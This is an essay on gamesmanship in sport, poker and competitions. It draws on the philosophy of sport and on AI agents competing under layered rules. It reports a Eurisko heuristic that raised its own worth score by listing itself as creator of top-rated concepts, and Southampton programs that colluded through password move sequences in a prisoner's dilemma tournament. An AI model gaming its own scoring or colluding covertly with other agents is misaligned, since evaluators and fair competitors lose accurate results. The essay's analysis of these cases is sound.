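# Gamesmanship by AI agents in games, negotiations and competitions

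## What gamesmanship is and how rules come in layers

Gamesmanship is the pursuit of an advantage by means that a contest's written rules allow but that go against its accepted norms. It is primarily a sporting term, but people also use it for negotiations and elections. It now applies to AI agents too, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little supervision. These agents play games, haggle and enter competitions, so somebody has to decide whether they should use such tactics.

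Bluffing in poker is a widely admired form of deception. At the 2003 World Series of Poker, Chris Moneymaker, an amateur from Tennessee, bet all his chips against the professional Sam Farha with only a king high. Farha held a pair of nines and guessed aloud that Moneymaker had missed his flush, but folded anyway. The television commentator Norman Chad called it "the Bluff of the Century" (CNN, 2021). It later won an award as the most memorable televised hand, according to PokerGO, which streams the old broadcasts.

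The other case is from football. On 29 November 2025 the Manchester City goalkeeper, Gianluigi Donnarumma, went down for treatment while his team was struggling against Leeds United. During the two-minute stoppage, City's manager, Pep Guardiola, called his players to the touchline and changed their tactics. City won 3–2. The BBC's *Man City 'bend rules' to deny Leeds* reported that the Leeds manager, Daniel Farke, said everyone knew why Donnarumma had gone down. Guardiola said he had believed the injury was genuine, and Newsday (2025) adds that he told his reserve goalkeeper to warm up. The officials took no action.

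People celebrated Moneymaker's bluff but complained about Donnarumma's injury. Deception alone can't explain the difference, because Moneymaker certainly meant to deceive his opponent, while Donnarumma may not have deceived anybody. Punishment can't explain it either, since neither man was punished.

### Gamesmanship and its neighbours

The English humorist Stephen Potter popularized the word "gamesmanship" with his comic manual of 1947, *The Theory and Practice of Gamesmanship*. He did not coin the word, which was in print by 1939. The manual's subtitle, *The Art of Winning Games without Actually Cheating*, is still a fair definition. Potter traced gamesmanship to a tennis match in which he and the philosopher C. E. M. Joad were losing to two younger and fitter students. Joad hit a return straight into the back netting, twelve feet beyond the line, and then asked the students in an even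 tone to say clearly whether the ball had been in or out. They offered to replay the point, but Joad declined. His polite question broke no rule of tennis, but its hint that the students' manners had fallen short put them off for the rest of the match, and the older pair won.

Cheating means breaking a rule of the contest, usually in secret, to gain an advantage. The standard modern example is the cyclist Lance Armstrong's use of banned drugs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) points out that people disagree about whether it is cheating to break a rule only to make up for an earlier refereeing error, or to violate a custom that no rule covers. For the philosopher Nicholas Dixon, cheating is deceitful rule breaking, according to Morgan's summary of his view in *Competition and Fair Play*.

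A strategic foul involves no deceit. The player breaks a rule deliberately and openly, and accepts the penalty because the breach is worth more. For example, a defender who pulls an attacker's shirt to stop a promising attack knows he will get a yellow card, but thinks stopping the attack is worth it. Dixon classes such fouls as gamesmanship. It seems better to keep them separate, because the defender openly breaks a written rule and accepts the set penalty, whereas Joad broke no written rule and faced no penalty. Philosophers of sport disagree about the separate question of whether either of them did wrong.

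Poor manners are easier to distinguish from gamesmanship. A tennis player who refuses to shake hands after losing breaks a custom but gains nothing by it. Ordinary strategy gains an advantage without offending anyone. When Farke changed his team's formation at half-time in the match at Manchester, no one complained, though the change gave City far more trouble than any trick would have.

The border between gamesmanship and strategy is the weakest of these. Leslie Howe, whose account Morgan also summarises, defines gamesmanship as either manipulating the rules artfully without violating them or using tactics meant to upset an opponent's mental balance. Coughing as an opponent is about to putt clearly fits. But a basketball team that slows the game down to frustrate a faster side also upsets its opponents, and people call that tactics. Some philosophers conclude that no line exists and that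 gamesmanship is simply good strategy. A more modest conclusion is that the line depends on what the participants disapprove of, and so on them as much as on the act. The line can then differ between two clubs playing the same sport and change over time, and an outsider, human or machine, won't find it in the rulebook.

### What it is to play a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known answer to why a player who wants to win should accept rules at all. He wrote the book partly to oppose Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that games have no single feature in common, and he found four features in every game.

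Suits defined playing a game by four elements. The first is a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a small ball into a hole. The second is a limit on the means of reaching it. The third is the rules that set those limits, which always rule out some easier way. For example, a golfer may not walk up to the hole and drop the ball in. The fourth is the players' attitude of accepting the rules just because doing so makes the game possible. Suits called this the lusory attitude, from the Latin for play, and summarized his definition by saying that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

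The attitude matters even when no rule is broken. On Suits's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, someone who has decided to break the rules whenever she can do so unseen is not really playing, even if the chance never comes and she keeps every rule. Joad was playing, because he accepted the rules of tennis and looked for advantage in what they left open. An AI agent whose only aim is a high score is a harder case. If it keeps to the rules merely because the software rejects illegal moves, or because penalties lower its score, then on a strict reading of Suits it makes the moves of a game without playing one.

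### Layers of rules

Accepting "the rules" is more complicated than Suits's golf example suggests, because players in a contest are subject to several sets of rules at once. One layer is the written text. Another is the way officials apply it, which may be looser or stricter than the wording. Participants also add their own customs. Philosophers of sport use the term "ethos of the game" for the resulting shared, mostly unwritten understanding of how to apply the rules and which tactics are acceptable. Law and ordinary morality also still apply during a contest. A boxer who swung a baseball bat at his opponent would both break the rules of boxing and commit an assault.

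An act can be allowed under some of these layers of rules and forbidden under others. Farke conceded that the goalkeeper's break was "within the rules", and Fox Sports' *Leeds coach accuses Man City of gamesmanship with Donnarumma injury break* also describes it as gamesmanship. But under Law 12 in *Laws of the Game & FA Rules*, published by English football's governing body, a referee must caution a player who tries to deceive him by feigning injury. So if Donnarumma was faking an injury, he broke a written rule and, by the definitions above, was cheating.

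A referee can almost never prove during a match that a player is faking an injury, and one who guesses wrong leaves an injured man without treatment. Farke asked the fourth official to step in and was told that the officials could do nothing. If the injury was faked, the act broke the written rules but was allowed under the rules as officials enforce them. Whether it broke custom is unclear, since Farke called the move smart but doubted in the same interview that it was fair play. The advantage came from the touchline talk, which was a separate act. Nothing in Law 12 forbids a manager to instruct his players while a physio works. Phil Foden, who scored the winning goal, called the break crucial.

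Football's international rule-making board then approved a trial change to the written rules for the 2026–27 season, which the FA announced in July 2026 in *Goalkeeper injury trials* (2026). Shaw (2026) reports in *Premier League to adopt 'goalkeeper tactical timeout' rule in 2026-27* that when a goalkeeper's injury stops play, his manager must send an outfield player off the pitch for at least a minute after the restart. The rule does not apply if the goalkeeper is bleeding, has collided with an outfield player who also needs attention, or needs immediate treatment after a foul that earned a free kick. The rule puts a team that uses the tactic at a disadvantage, without requiring the referee to judge whether the goalkeeper is pretending.

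The opposite happened in an 1887 baseball game, when the umpire penalized an act that the written rules allowed. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just crossed home plate when he got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher, who was trying to tag another Louisville runner. The rules then barred only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a base runner because he had scored. The umpire still called the other runner out. His decision stood, and the rulemakers later changed the rules to match it.

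Some philosophers think that the officials' layer relieves players of much of their responsibility. Steffen Borge defends Diego Maradona's famous handball goal on this ground. According to Morgan's summary, Borge argues that elite players agree to try to win and leave enforcement to the referee, so Maradona had no duty to report himself. In a park game without a referee, he would have had to call the foul and disallow the goal. If Borge is right, an AI agent competing where nobody checks each move is like the park player and owes its opponents more than a professional footballer does.

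An AI agent is also subject to rules from the company that developed it and instructions from its user, two layers that no human player has in quite this form. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, directs them to follow a "chain of command". In a 2026 account of its approach, OpenAI described that chain as the document plus applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise lists the company, the businesses that build products on the model, and end users as "principals" for whom Claude acts.

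Footballers take orders from a club, but nobody trained their dispositions to fit a document. OpenAI does train its models to fit one, though it conceded in 2025 that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI also revises the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update in August that, among other changes, clarified how a model should handle false premises. An agent could therefore meet the same opponent under the same rules of play in July and in September, but OpenAI's rules for the agent would have changed.

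Suppose a user enters Claude in a poker game and tells it to win. The rules and customs of poker allow bluffing, and neither the officials nor the user would object to it. But Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive" (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). Whether a bluff breaks the developer's layer of rules depends on what counts as deceptive.

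### Three views of what binds a player

When the layers conflict, someone has to decide which one binds. Under what philosophers call formalism, only the written rules do. Strict formalists add that one cannot break a game's rules and play it at the same time, which oddly implies that a false start would end a sprint instead of leading to a restart. They reply by separating the rules that make up the game from the rules for what happens after a breach. Graham McFee objects that we cannot tell which is which from the text alone. One deliberate handball to stop a counter-attack is a foul with a known penalty, but if every player handled the ball all the time, the game would no longer be football.

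The problem with formalism is plainer for gamesmanship, because formalism gives no grounds for objecting to anything the rulebook leaves out. A formalist therefore can't criticize Joad's question or the cough on the green, and a formalist agent in Mack's position would block the catcher at every opportunity.

Conventionalism holds that the rules bind as the players understand them. Fred D'Agostino, who introduced the idea of a game's ethos in 1981, argued that unofficial conventions determine how the formal rules apply in practice. This explains much that formalism can't. Footballers put the ball out of play when someone needs medical attention, though no written rule requires it, and a player who carried on would be widely criticized. Amateurs in a park often drop the offside rule and are still playing football.

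But conventionalism would seem to make even vile conventions binding, such as a team's shared understanding that nobody passes to a Black teammate. William Morgan has answered that we can judge the shallow conventions, which merely coordinate play, by deeper ones about what the sport is for. His critics ask how we should then judge the deep ones, and it is hard to see how he could answer without appealing to something other than convention.

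The third view, interpretivism or broad internalism, holds that rules should be read in light of the principles that make the best sense of the contest. Robert Simon and John Russell modelled it on Ronald Dworkin's theory of law, in which judges read statutes in light of principles such as justice. Russell used Mack's case as an example. He argued that if the umpire had applied the rules as written, baseball would have turned into a "nine-inning-long wrestling match", when its purpose is to test running, batting, throwing and catching.

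That seems right about Mack, but it helps less with Donnarumma. One interpretivist could say that football tests whether a team can solve its problems while the ball is moving, so a pause obtained by pretence spoils the test. Another could answer that a manager's quickness in using any pause is part of the excellence on display. Critics complain that the principles are too vague to guide decisions, and this case seems to support them. Another worry arises when the interpreter is a competitor. The 1887 umpire had authority to settle the matter and no stake in the result. A player or AI agent who acts on a private theory of what the game is for lacks that authority and has a stake in the result, although the risk is small when the theory only leads it to hold back.

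### Lying, misleading and withholding

The three views concern which rules bind. Many of the disputed tactics are also deceptions, and deceptions differ in kind. On the standard philosophical definition, as *Lying and Deception* states it, you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. (Several philosophers now deny that the intent is necessary.)

A person can mislead without saying anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a man believes there is a board meeting on Wednesday but none on Thursday. He says there is none on Thursday so that his listener will conclude there is none all week. Withholding leaves someone without a true belief, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping a person from one is a form of deception.

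Moneymaker's bluff was not a lie on the usual account, because a lie is an assertion and a bet asserts nothing. A bet commits money to the pot on terms that the rules fix, whether the hand is strong or weak. The bluff does resemble misleading, since Moneymaker hoped that Farha would form a false belief. But the man with the board meeting exploits his listener's trust that he is being helpful, and Farha did not trust Moneymaker in that way. He knew that players bet on bad hands and said so at the table. Moneymaker also withheld information, but he had no duty to reveal his cards because poker is a game of hidden cards.

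*The Moral Poker Face*, a paper on bluffing inside and outside games, takes a stricter view. It classes bluffing as a type of deception, but excuses it in games because the players know it is part of the game, which people in everyday life do not. Horn, in *Practice to deceive*, finds that philosophers and lawyers disagree about what bluffing is. The disagreement matters less in poker, where both accounts allow Moneymaker's bluff, than in a setting where one side does not know that bluffing is going on.

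A goalkeeper who sits down unhurt and signals for the physio is in such a setting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists whether one can lie without words as a disputed question, so the signal may be a lie or only a way of misleading. Either way, the referee stops the match because he trusts that the request for help is sincere, and he never agreed to a game in which it might not be.

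## Deliberate fouls and mind games in sport

Some of the most disputed tactics in sport involve no deception. On 1 February 1981, Australia and New Zealand played the third one-day cricket match of a best-of-five final in Melbourne, with one win each. New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie, so the batter, Brian McKechnie, had to hit it over the boundary without a bounce. To prevent this, the Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball underarm along the ground. McKechnie blocked it and threw his bat away in frustration, and Australia won.

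Cricinfo's *Law 24* reproduces the code then in force, which allowed underarm bowling if the umpire told the batter beforehand. Nobody expected it in an international match, though, and Trevor Chappell later admitted that it "wasn't in the spirit of the game", according to ESPN's *Underhand, underarm*. New Zealand's prime minister called it an act of cowardice, and Australia's said it went against the traditions of the game. As Greg Chappell walked off, a little girl tugged his sleeve and told him he had cheated.

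She was wrong about the underarm ball, which broke no rule, but the delivery was illegal because the Australians had set their field incorrectly. The umpires should have called a no-ball, as NZHistory's *Trevor Chappell bowls underarm* points out. Under the same code, a no-ball gave the batting side a run and did not count towards the over, so McKechnie would have faced another ball and could have won the match with a six.

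A few people defended the Chappells. Tony Greig, a former England captain, blamed McKechnie for not flicking the ball up with his toe and hitting it for six. When the New Zealanders tried this some years later, they took 30 or 40 attempts to hit the ball at all, and it went 40 metres when a six needed about 90. ESPN also recalls that when the West Indies needed four from the last ball of a match the previous season, England's captain, Mike Brearley, put every fielder on the boundary, including the wicketkeeper, and hardly anyone complained.

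Within two days of the underarm delivery, the former batsman Don Bradman rewrote the tournament's playing conditions, in time for the next match (Brettig, 2021, *How an off-field battle played a role in the underarm delivery*). The International Cricket Council then banned underarm bowling in one-day cricket. In 2000, Marylebone Cricket Club (MCC), which writes the general laws of cricket, barred it except by special agreement before the match (MCC's *Law 24 No Ball*).

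Luis Suárez's handball at the 2010 World Cup broke a written rule. In the last moments of extra time in the quarter-final, the Uruguayan forward used his hands to stop a Ghanaian shot on the goal line. The referee sent him off and awarded a penalty kick, as the laws required. Ghana missed it, and Uruguay won the shootout. Professionals miss roughly one penalty in four, and each side has about an even chance in a shootout, so Suárez had turned near-certain defeat into about a one-in-eight chance of winning.

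People both condemned and admired Luis Suárez for his deliberate handball. In *When a Foul is Not a Foul*, Black (2026) distinguishes such fouls from cheating by whether the tactic depends on concealment. Suárez's handball worked even though the referee saw it, whereas Diego Maradona's handled goal would have been disallowed if the referee had seen the handball. Football has kept its sanction of a red card and a penalty for a deliberate handball that stops a goal. Rugby union is harsher, because the referee awards a try if foul play prevented a probable one.

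Basketball coaches made the deliberate foul a routine tactic. Shaquille O'Neal was one of the most dominant players in the NBA, but he made only a little over half of his free throws, the unguarded shots that follow a foul. Opponents therefore fouled him on purpose, a strategy known as "Hack-a-Shaq". If a player makes a share *p* of his free throws, two of them yield 2*p* points on average. Fouling him helps the defending team whenever 2*p* is less than his team would average by playing on. At *p* = 0.5, the foul gives up one point on average, slightly less than a strong offense scores per possession.

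Coaches who used the tactic broke a rule openly, knew the penalty, and expected the officials to call every foul. It was controversial but well known. Gregg Popovich, the San Antonio coach who used it most, once had O'Neal fouled five seconds into a game as a joke, then gave him two thumbs up from the bench.

The NBA eventually increased the penalty. Since 2016, if a team fouls an opponent away from the ball in the last two minutes of any quarter, the opponent's team gets one free throw and keeps possession. Previously, this rule applied only at the end of the game. The fouled team can choose its best shooter for the free throw and then continue its possession, so the foul now loses points on average. The rule doesn't cover the first ten minutes of each quarter, when the foul can still be worthwhile.

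### Howe's case against gamesmanship

Leslie Howe's "Gamesmanship" (2004) is the most discussed philosophical case against tactics of this kind, though it allows more of them than one might expect. The gamesman tries to "win one game by playing another", a phrase quoted in Cartlidge's *Gamesmanship in Professional Darts* (2021). Howe does not call this unfair, because sport partly tests composure, and an opponent who loses his temper has failed that part of the test.

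Howe's objection to gamesmanship depends on whether it is weak or strong. Weak gamesmanship includes hiding injuries from opponents and the brushback pitch in baseball, thrown close to the batter to drive him away from the plate. According to Morgan, Howe considers such tactics acceptable and even required, because they treat the opponent as a full participant and challenge him to do his best. Strong gamesmanship includes diving in football, serious intimidation, physical harm and abuse of officials. Howe condemns it because it hinders athletic development and fails to respect opponents as persons.

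Several of Howe's examples of strong gamesmanship, such as diving, break written rules, so by her own definition they are not gamesmanship. Without them, the strong category covers only tactics like legal but vicious intimidation, and her case against gamesmanship is narrower than it first appears. It does seem to apply to the underarm ball, which gave McKechnie no chance to do his best at anything like normal batting.

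Howe also argues that gamesmanship shows a failure of self-respect. The gamesman doubts that he can win without tricks, and if he relies on them he won't develop the ability he lacks. This may be true of some players, but it doesn't seem to fit Greg Chappell, who scored 90 in the Melbourne match and a match-winning 87 two days later. He was exhausted and resented the schedule, and Brettig thinks he wanted to avoid an extra match. Chappell called the underarm ball a cry for help. Neither explanation suggests that he doubted his batting. The argument is also hard to apply to an AI agent.

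### Gamesmanship as excellence

Unlike Howe, who criticizes gamesmanship, Leota and Turp argue in "Gamesmanship as Strategic Excellence" (2020) that effective gamesmanship is simply good play. They limit this claim to competitive sport, where the purpose is to identify the better athlete or team, and exclude youth and social sport.

Howe had tied excellence to the skills that a sport prescribes. Leota and Turp answer that rules set a goal, forbid certain ways of reaching it, and leave everything else open. Dennis Rodman, one of basketball's best defenders, went entire games without taking a shot, and a footballer who never heads the ball is still playing football. Cartlidge objects that some rules do prescribe skills, such as those requiring darts players to throw overarm and race walkers to keep one foot on the ground. He is right about those sports, but his objection weakens the argument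 only slightly, since even the rules of darts don't mention most of what a good player does.

Leota and Turp conclude that gamesmanship is no different from any other legal strategy. In the 2016 NBA finals, for example, Cleveland slowed the game to about 92 possessions, down from the 99 Golden State had averaged in a record-breaking season. If that is good strategy, they see no reason to treat a legal mind game differently.

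Cartlidge's best counterexample is "grouping", landing all three darts close together. No rule mentions it, but anyone who knows darts can see it is a skill of the game, because players who group well score more. He contrasts it with Gerwyn Price's behaviour in the final of the 2018 Grand Slam. Price celebrated his throws so loudly and aggressively that his opponent, Gary Anderson, grew angry and lost eight of the last ten legs. No specific rule forbade this, but it had nothing to do with throwing darts accurately. The sport's regulator fined Price £11,500 for gamesmanship in that match and an earlier one.

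Cartlidge admits that he can't classify one case as either gamesmanship or strategy. In a 2020 world championship quarter-final, Michael van Gerwen was almost certain to lose a leg to Darius Labanauskas, who needed 141 for a perfect finish. Van Gerwen aimed for the same 141 himself, which made sense only as a way to unsettle Labanauskas, yet all he did was throw darts at the board. The line between gamesmanship and strategy is therefore blurred, but it still separates Price's behaviour from good grouping.

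Nicholas Dixon would reject another premise, that excellence means playing in the way that gives the best chance of winning within the rules. As Morgan explains, Dixon counts a victory by gamesmanship as a failed contest, like one decided by a refereeing error, because the winner has not shown that it is the better team. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it grants that a tactic was legal and effective but still denies that it was excellent. The underarm ball secured Australia's win without showing anything about which side was better at cricket.

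Leota and Turp also hold that competitors need to obey only the current rules. During a playoff game, the ice hockey player Sean Avery stood in front of the opposing goalkeeper and waved a stick in his face. The league banned this the next day. On Leota and Turp's view, the tactic was excellent until the ban and illegitimate afterwards. Cartlidge asks why the league would have banned it unless something was already wrong with it.

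That question doesn't fully settle the matter, because rule-makers also ban things for reasons other than bad conduct. MCC's *Changes to the Laws of Cricket* includes a new limit on "bunny hop" catches, in which a fielder jumps repeatedly from outside the boundary to keep the ball in play. Such a catch may look silly, but it takes agility and wrongs nobody. The ICC, however, said it banned underarm bowling because such deliveries were "not within the spirit of the game". It evidently thought that a player could act wrongly before any rule forbade the act.

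Leota and Turp agree with Howe that athletes should be ready for attempts to unsettle them. When Price taunted Dimitri van den Bergh in 2021 by imitating his entrance dance, van den Bergh said afterwards that he was pleased, because it meant his good play had unsettled Price. Cartlidge accepts the point but adds that, ideally, the only pressure in a match should come from how well the opponent plays. One can admire van den Bergh's composure and still think Price should not have taunted him.

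### Whether strategic fouls are wrong

Suárez and the coaches who had O'Neal fouled can't use Leota and Turp's defence, because they broke the rules. Philosophers have argued about deliberate fouls separately, often using Cesar Torres's distinction between constitutive and restorative skills. Constitutive skills are the basic skills of a sport, such as dribbling, passing and shooting in basketball. Restorative skills, such as free-throw shooting, are used after a foul.

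Warren Fraleigh argues that strategic fouls are wrong because they make restorative skills too important, when a match should mainly test what the sport exists to test. Robert Simon replies that a penalty can be a condition of using a strategy, so a team that accepts the penalty has done nothing forbidden. He adds that restorative skills can be as demanding as constitutive ones, as when an ice hockey team defends with a player short or a basketball player shoots a free throw with the game at stake. He thinks that if two teams are equal in constitutive skills, the one with better restorative skills is the better team.

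Hack-a-Shaq partly supports each of them. O'Neal was poor at free throws, and it is hard to see why opponents should have ignored that. But a game that keeps stopping so that one man can shoot free throws has become a different contest. As Black argues, it therefore matters how often teams foul. One shirt-pull leaves a football match intact, but if defenders stopped every counter-attack that way, the match would mostly test how teams manage their yellow cards.

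J. S. Russell counts strategic fouls among the "competitive shenanigans" that sport should tolerate, and compares them to paying a toll to cross a bridge. The comparison works for an occasional foul but fails when fouls become common, because a toll bridge's owner wants more people to pay, while the NBA changed its rules because too many teams were fouling deliberately.

Matz, a philosopher who played college and club basketball, took the strictest position in 2022, arguing that all strategic fouling in basketball is unethical because the point of the game is the full display of its skills. He cites the history of the fouling rules, which have changed mainly to reward skill and let players move more freely. He adds that a deliberate foul involves physical contact and makes the fouled player want to retaliate.

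Matz also answers Simon's case of two equal teams, arguing that a team fouls at the end of a game because it is behind, and that it is behind because its constitutive skills were worse. This is a good reply about late fouls meant to stop the clock, but it works less well against Hack-a-Shaq, which a team can use when it is level or ahead.

In *Strategic Fouls*, Flynn (2017) takes a position between these, that many strategic fouls are excusable even if nothing justifies them. To justify an act is to show that it was not wrong, whereas to excuse it is to accept that it was wrong but not hold it against the person. Flynn argues that winning has some value beyond the skill that produces it, and that it is unreasonable to demand that even an ethical competitor always put the standards of the game first. Flynn thinks the limits of this excuse match the fouls that people commonly accept.

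This would explain why the same handball drew both condemnation and admiration. It also seems to fit Suárez better than a coach who plans his fouls before the game. The pressure of competition is less of an excuse the more calmly someone plans a breach, and Suárez had only an instant to react at the end of a World Cup quarter-final.

### Playing without a referee

Borge defends Maradona by arguing that elite footballers, unlike players in a park game, never agreed to referee themselves. He even thinks it would be wrong for an elite player to report his own handball.

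The Melbourne match raises a difficulty for this. Earlier in the day, Martin Snedden said he had caught Greg Chappell, who had 52 runs. Chappell would not take his word for it, and the umpires ruled him not out, although television replays showed a good catch. Chappell left the decision to the officials, as Borge recommends, but many people thought he should have trusted Snedden. The written laws also made captains responsible for keeping play within the spirit of the game (Cricinfo's *Law 42*). A captain who accepts that law has agreed to do some policing, even with two umpires on the field. The presence of a referee therefore doesn't settle what players have agreed to, which depends on the sport.

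In a club tennis match without an umpire, each player calls the balls that land on her own side. If she calls a good ball out, she cheats, and Borge can explain why, since judging honestly was part of what she agreed to. Prize money would not change this, because there would still be nobody else to make the calls.

Players' duties are less clear when an umpire is present but looking the other way. On Borge's account, they seem to owe nothing more because they have handed over enforcement, even though nobody is enforcing the rules at that moment. That would let a player do whatever she liked whenever the umpire looked away. More plausibly, players hand over the job of deciding doubtful cases but keep the duty to follow the rules. The same problem arises for AI agents in tests that a program scores and no person watches.

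### Writing the spirit of a game into its laws

Rule-makers could try writing these unwritten expectations down. Cricket had already done so, briefly, by the time Trevor Chappell bowled his underarm ball. Law 42 made captains responsible for the spirit of the game, made the umpires the sole judges of fair play, and required them to call "dead ball" if play was unfair. The umpires could have cancelled Chappell's delivery on that ground, but they let it stand.

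In the late 1990s two former England captains, Colin Cowdrey and Ted Dexter, pressed for a fuller statement of the spirit of cricket. MCC added it to the 2000 code as a preamble, warning that abusing the spirit "causes injury to the game itself" (MCC's *Spirit of Cricket*). MCC explained in its preface that it had until then assumed everyone involved understood and accepted the spirit without a written statement. A version of the preamble remains in MCC's *The Laws of Cricket* (2026), which took effect in October. It puts the main responsibility for fair play on the captains and tells players to respect their opponents, accept the umpire's decision and "play hard and play fair".

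A clause like this can settle who is responsible for conduct that no specific rule covers. It also weakens the excuse that an act was within the rules, and gives rule-makers a stated reason to ban it later. But it can't resolve disagreements about whether a particular act is unfair.

In cricket, a batter waiting at the bowler's end often edges forward to get a head start on a run. Instead of bowling, the bowler can knock the bails off the stumps at that end and get him out. This run-out is called a "Mankad" after Vinoo Mankad, who dismissed an Australian batter this way in 1947. It is legal, but many people have considered it against the spirit of cricket. One can call the bowler sneaky or say that the batter was stealing ground, and an instruction to play fair supports either complaint.

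MCC responded to the dispute in 2022 by announcing that it would move the dismissal from the law on unfair play to the law on run-outs, without changing the wording (RNZ (2022)). It has since reworded the run-out law for the 2026 edition to make it clearer, but still describes it as controversial.

Heather Knight, then England's captain, argued in the 2024 Wisden almanack that there was a case for dropping the preamble. She called it "well-meaning but wishy-washy" and said that people had used it to vilify players who were only following the laws. She also pointed out that the spirit of cricket means different things in different parts of the world. In the same edition, Chris Cowdrey, another former England captain, defended it as the foundation of cricket's reputation as a model of fairness.

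Knight still wants sportsmanship, and says that primary school children understand the idea when she explains it. Her point about different cultures seems the most serious, because a vague standard can work among people who already share customs but gives a newcomer little help. MCC still writes specific rules when someone finds a new trick. One of its 2026 changes came from a bowler who lobbed the ball very high and grabbed it before the batter could play it, which the laws now treat as deliberate obstruction.

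## Two early programs that won tournaments by unexpected means

A computer program plays a game from the rules its programmer enters, without the customs that human players share. Over the July 4 weekend of 1981, players of the science-fiction war game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, for a national championship in fleet design. Each entrant spent an imaginary budget of one trillion credits on warships, and the fleets then fought each other. Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford who had never played Traveller before, won with a fleet he had developed with his program Eurisko.

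### How Eurisko designed its fleet

Designing one ship meant weighing about fifty factors, such as armour, fuel and engines, and a fleet could have as many as 100 ships. No computer could try every combination. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) explains that Lenat gave the program descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, some as general as "weapon" and others as specific as "beam laser". Each concept had a score for its worth, up to 1,000. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, analysed the results, adjusted the designs and tried again. Energy guns, for example, started with a score of 500 but dropped to 100 after armour easily stopped them in the simulated battles.

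The first changes were random. Eurisko then turned the patterns it found into rules of thumb, such as favouring more ships, more armour and smaller ships, and used them to guide later designs. The process took weeks and about 10,000 simulated battles.

Lenat left Eurisko running each night and read the results in the morning, encouraging the promising ideas and weeding out mistakes. He credited 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them, while he saw the significance of the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time.

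Most other entrants brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. According to a listing that collins355 posted for other players in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, 75 of the 96 were identical missile ships built into asteroids. In the first battle, the opponent destroyed fifty of Eurisko's ships but lost nineteen of its own twenty. Most opponents surrendered within minutes, and one resigned without firing a shot.

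The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. The design came from one of Eurisko's simulated battles, in which a lifeboat survived round after round when the rest of its fleet was gone. The program also designed a ship just to destroy lifeboats, in case an opponent had the same idea.

Much of this story rests on Lenat's word because, according to the forum LessWrong, he released neither the code nor the technical specifications in his lifetime. But a 1982 draft by a man who ran Traveller tournaments supports its main point. Housman (1982), *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, reports that armoured "Rocks" won in 1981, when many people had expected sleek "Star Destroyers" to. A similar but less extreme fleet came second to Eurisko's, so human players were evidently finding the same weakness in the rules.

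### The second win

Housman proposed more than a dozen changes. He wanted to limit ammunition because missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, and some games had lasted over 400 turns without a result. He suggested that a roll of twelve should always hit a fighter, since some ships were impossible to hit. He also wanted to let players abandon damaged ships, which could have created a new trick. According to a note in the draft, a fleet's agility would depend only on the ships still in action, so a player could make a fleet more agile by abandoning a crippled ship, though that ship would count as a loss.

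Lenat told Johnson that the organisers changed the rules significantly for 1982 and announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. In the first year, that would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning design, but by 1982 it had rules of thumb general enough to apply to the new version, and it won again. Lenat may also have had some warning, because a copy of Housman's draft was in a Stanford computer directory under his initials by 4 February 1982.

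Lenat said the organisers were "very unhappy" and asked him not to compete again. They said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he stayed away.

Neither win was clearly gamesmanship. Contestants had to design the best fleet that a trillion credits could buy under the published rules, and Eurisko's fleet was a good design. The other contestants laughed at the 1981 fleet before losing to it, according to a passage by the engineer Eric Drexler in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*, but their surprise doesn't show that players had any custom against slow, ugly ships. The unhittable lifeboat is closer to gamesmanship because it relied on a gap in the dice tables, but anyone could have built it and every opponent could see it.

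The 1981 result also made the contest more informative, because it showed that the rules rewarded something different from what most players had expected. The second win threatened the tournament in another way, because hobbyists who meet for a weekend to see who is the best designer have little reason to come if a program that has fought thousands of practice battles always wins. That would justify asking Lenat to stay out even if he had done nothing wrong.

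One of Eurisko's own rules of thumb came closer to cheating than the fleet did, since the fleet had to defeat its opponents. During one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a newly discovered rule kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. It looked for the concepts with the highest scores and entered its own name as their creator.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the Southampton entries

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the usual points, with the first player's score first.

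| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the same players meet for many rounds, cooperating can score more, because each can punish the other's defections later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this repeated game, in which every program played every other and the highest total won. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

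Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham organised an anniversary competition in 2004. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) point out in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* that Axelrod had limited researchers to one program each, but the new organisers explicitly invited multiple entries. Rogers, Dash and colleagues, who were the Southampton team, entered many programs.

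Their programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections that served as a password. When an ordinary member of a team recognised its leader, it cooperated for the rest of the game while the leader defected. Over 200 rounds, the leader scored nearly 1,000 points and the member almost none, whereas mutual cooperation would have given each 600. Against outsiders, ordinary members always defected after the password, which held a sensible opponent to about 1 point a round.

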